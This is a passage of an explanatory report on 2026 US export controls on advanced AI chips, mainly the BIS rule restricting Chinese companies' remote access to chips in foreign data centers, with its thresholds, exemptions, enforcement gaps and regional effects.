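Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In July 2026, senators moved to include three bills on chip exports: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Remote Access Security Act was not among them.

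The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The main provisions of these bills would not stop an arrangement like Aolani's. Location tracking, for instance, could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia, but not who was using it from Beijing.

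Under the AI Overwatch Act, before licensing exports of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the exports would not help unauthorized parties gain remote access, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). This requirement would affect new licensed sales, not chips already available to rent in Malaysia.

The final version of the defense bill may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that the bill also targeted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers, with language that McCormick supported. McCormick is the lead sponsor of the Senate's Remote Access Security Act, so negotiators may have added part of his proposal to the bill. But this is a single secondhand report, published before negotiators released the final text.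 It is unclear whether the language would restrict rentals directly or only give BIS the power to restrict them.

Senate Banking chair Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill. Both chambers would still have to pass the final bill. Scott's committee had held the Remote Access Security Act since January, but his reported endorsement covered only the three bills in the package.

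The White House's position was less clear. When Democrats pressed for the chip bills in September, spokesman Kush Desai defended the administration's existing controls in a statement published by Roll Call, but did not say there whether Trump supported the legislation. Reports of Scott's endorsement did not include a White House position either. A year earlier, the White House had backed Nvidia's effort to keep another of Banks's chip bills out of the defense package.

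## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. It acted without waiting for Congress, under the same 2018 law that the Remote Access Security Act would amend. The regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), is an interim final rule, so it took effect when the government published it on November 19, and BIS may change it after public comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule was 132 pages long and that BIS issued it without prior notice.

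The rule has two main license requirements. One covers chips going to any data center abroad that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The other covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

### Data centers with Chinese customers

The requirement for data centers with Chinese customers is an end-use control, so it depends on how the chips will be used, not where they are shipped. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips counted. Indirect access also counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the control by renting through a reseller.

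The control applies to data centers in Malaysia, Norway or Japan if their customers have parent companies in arms-embargoed countries. Johnson incorrectly described it as applying to data centers located in the embargoed countries.

The new control drops the condition in BIS's May 2025 policy statement that the exporter must know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. An exporter needs a license once it knows that ByteDance will be a large enough tenant, even if ByteDance only wants to train a chatbot.

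BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on chips for a Chinese company's own data center abroad, where it reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS could therefore approve some rentals to Chinese companies while continuing to refuse them the chips.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS adds together the chips at "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them divide up work and copy data so that they operate as one. For example, if an operator rents a Chinese company 200 B200 chips at each of three linked sites, each site is below the threshold, but the combined total is well above it.

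The control appears to depend on the data center as a whole, not on the chips in a given shipment. If a site provides more than the threshold to Chinese tenants, an exporter may need a license even for chips meant for other customers there. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

The control also covers foreign products that contain the chip. Under many US export rules, a foreign-made product falls outside US jurisdiction if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts. That exception does not apply here, so assembling the servers in Taiwan, for instance, would not remove the requirement.

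### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach 12 million. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, based on Nvidia's published performance figures, so about 333 of them reach 12 million. Since a Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, a data center could rent four racks to Chinese companies without a license, but not five. At the price in ByteDance's Malaysian plan, five racks cost about $25 million.

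The 36,000 B200s in that plan would have an aggregate TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 108 times the threshold. The aggregate TPP of ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway is about six times the threshold.

Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and writes that it covers almost any AI data center. The threshold is also low compared with the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Chips with a combined TPP of 12 million can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted a model. The planned Malaysian cluster could do it in about two weeks. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

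The threshold still allows Chinese companies to train small models abroad or refine existing ones. They may also be able to run finished models at several unlinked sites, since different machines can answer different users' questions. Training a large model that way is much harder because the chips must constantly exchange results.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS excluded these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

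The exemption matters most for a company like ByteDance, which could plausibly need a great many chips for TikTok's main feature, a feed of recommended videos. Thailand this year approved a $24.8 billion TikTok digital infrastructure project, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

The same B200s can train a recommendation model one week and a language model the next. If chips used for recommendations do not count toward the threshold, a tenant with 36,000 B200s could stay below it by declaring that it uses all but 333 of them for recommendations. The operator would then have to decide whether to believe the tenant.

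A written promise from the tenant would be the easiest check, but it would add little if the tenant was willing to lie. The operator could also examine power and network records. Serving recommendations produces a load that rises and falls with the number of people using the app, while training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. But companies also train recommenders, sometimes with methods similar to those behind language models, so these records alone might not show whether the tenant was training a language model. Inspecting the code and job logs would be more reliable, although ByteDance would have commercial reasons to refuse.

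The most practical arrangement may be to put recommenders on a separate cluster with its own network and let an outside auditor examine samples of the work. BIS could make this a condition of a license. It is harder to impose on a tenant that claims the exemption, because that tenant does not need a license.

### Shipments to five countries

The second license requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It applies whether or not the data center has any Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary may add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

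Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. Microsoft could therefore send Blackwell chips to its own data center in Johor without this license, but Aolani would need one to receive them there.

The exemption does not appear to free American companies from the control on data centers with Chinese customers. BIS describes it as an exception to "the license requirement for these five countries", and Morrison Foerster lists it only under that requirement. So an American cloud company planning to rent five Blackwell racks in Johor to ByteDance would still need a license for the chips.

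The new control does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from a data center in the United States, even though the same rental in Malaysia would require a license for the chips. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and a chip that stays in the United States is not an export.

BIS also warned foreign governments against tolerating evasion. It said it would consider responses including import restrictions, stricter treatment under the export rules, and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

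### Chips already in data centers

BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export, even when the customer is in Beijing. But the chips behind the service are subject to US export rules, and BIS can restrict what their owner does with them. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that in 2014 BIS reaffirmed its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. In Wiley's view, the new rule narrows that position considerably without entirely overturning it.

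The rule applies even after a chip has left the United States, because the export rules treat a change in its use or user within a foreign country as a transfer that may require a license. If a Malaysian data center now serves only local companies and later begins renting more than 12 million aggregate TPP to Chinese ones, its owner or operator will need a license, even if it took no part in the original sale.

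Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold are harder for BIS to regulate, because their chips are already installed and their use is not changing. BIS gave them 90 days from November 19, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) mistook this deadline for the date the whole rule would take effect.

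The penalty therefore mainly affects a data center's future chip supply. Losing access to new hardware would badly hurt Aolani, which plans to install 22,000 more Nvidia chips in early 2027. An operator that has all the chips it needs and a long lease with a Chinese tenant has less to lose. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS deal with such an operator more directly, by letting it require a license for the access itself.

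The rule also contains claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable" and advises companies to review their enforcement risk. Wiley says that before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing such access.

Operators have a good defense for ordinary commercial rentals, since they could rely on BIS's published opinions from 2009 and 2014. Those opinions would make it difficult to claim that the providers in the leases the Financial Times described had needed a license all along. BIS would have a stronger case if a Chinese tenant had taken control of the servers, or if a supplier had known that the tenant was training models for military intelligence, because existing rules already required a license in those circumstances.

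### Origins of the rule

BIS had been considering limits on cloud computing since at least October 2023, when it asked the public for suggestions. On August 7, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The review followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Before BIS announced the rule, two people familiar with the process told The Information that the Commerce Department was finalizing it (*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*).

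US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but probably not the rule itself. Officials could hardly have drafted 132 pages in the four days after the resignation, and work on remote access had been under way for months. But the scandal made delay riskier for the Commerce Department, which faced the prospect of close questioning in Congress about diversion.

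The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also took the unusual step of attributing its own rule to others. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

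BIS did not explain the attribution. The White House may have taken over because it thought BIS was moving too slowly, or BIS may have wanted to distance itself from the result. In either case, BIS must now decide on license applications and investigate violations under a rule that it says other parts of the government wrote.

### Effects in the first weeks

Chinese companies began preparing before the announcement. On November 12, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) cited three unnamed people who said that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared new restrictions. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The article does not report how much capacity, if any, they reserved.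 A reservation would be of limited use now because the 90-day period is for data centers that were already providing the service.

The rule may already have interrupted supply. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global on November 28 that Nvidia had told partners, including Dell and Supermicro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The insider attributed the pause to the new rule, while GameBusiness.jp had attributed a similar pause to suspected diversion. Both explanations could be true, because a supplier worried about diversion would have more reason to stop shipments once they required a license.

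At least one company's lenders have become more cautious too. Yicai Global reports that the company, which has a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, recently asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed the process, citing due diligence. Many banks have money at stake. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion in syndicated loans, which groups of banks make jointly, for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31 percent, European banks 19 percent and Chinese banks 12 percent.

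She expects owners with ties to China to suffer more than the banks. The two largest, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators and depend on China mainly through ByteDance. Their main tenants now need licensed chips and cannot use the exemption for American companies. American private equity firms own four of the ten operators and are considering selling them, which may be harder while buyers reassess the risks.

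Chen Jingwei, a data center expert, told Yicai Global that operators could look for customers outside China or install Chinese chips, but thought the chips still needed time to mature. Another industry insider doubted that the region could find enough other demand and expected construction to slow.

### Responses in Southeast Asia and China

Singapore's digital development and trade ministries said they were consulting affected companies about the rule's impact, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They did not endorse the rule or promise to enforce it, but said they "do not condone" companies using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, including export controls.

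The rule puts Southeast Asian governments in a difficult position. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that part of the region's appeal had been its professed neutrality, which let it combine American computing with Chinese demand. Data center operators now need Washington's permission to combine the two.

Chow reported that Beijing has denounced US chip curbs as a threat to global supply chains. Beijing can also retaliate, especially through its dominance of rare earths and other critical minerals. Garcia Herrero thinks the rule's future depends on talks between the two countries before their trade truce ends on January 10. That is more than five weeks before existing data centers must have their licenses.

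### The case for the rule and doubts about enforcement

BIS defends the rule by saying it logically extends existing controls on sales to Chinese companies. It argues that remote access to advanced chips could support the development of weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. As with the earlier controls, BIS bases its argument on what powerful models could do, and the rule applies to commercial developers even without evidence that a particular company has helped China's military.

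The rule is likely to hurt Chinese developers because they lack good substitutes. Garcia Herrero writes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100, which is a generation older than Blackwell. Chinese designers of AI chips must also compete with phone and car chipmakers for limited capacity at SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer. At the same time, BIS narrowed the ways foreign manufacturers can show that advanced chips they make for certain designers, including Chinese ones, are not subject to the strictest controls.

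Enforcement will depend heavily on companies that profit from the rentals. Data centers and exporters must check whether customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, but a customer can hide its owners behind a foreign company, as CSET had warned. Even if the customer hides nothing, a Chinese parent can be easy to miss in documents as vague as Nscale's description of ByteDance's subsidiary. An exporter that reasonably relied on such documents might lack the "knowledge" that triggers the license requirement.

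Large clusters will be easier to police than small ones. At Aolani's reported power use, 36,000 chips would need about 75 megawatts, and few companies can supply the hardware or rent it all, so investigators would have a short list of possible tenants. A group of four-rack rentals under different company names would be much harder to detect, but also much less useful for training a leading model.
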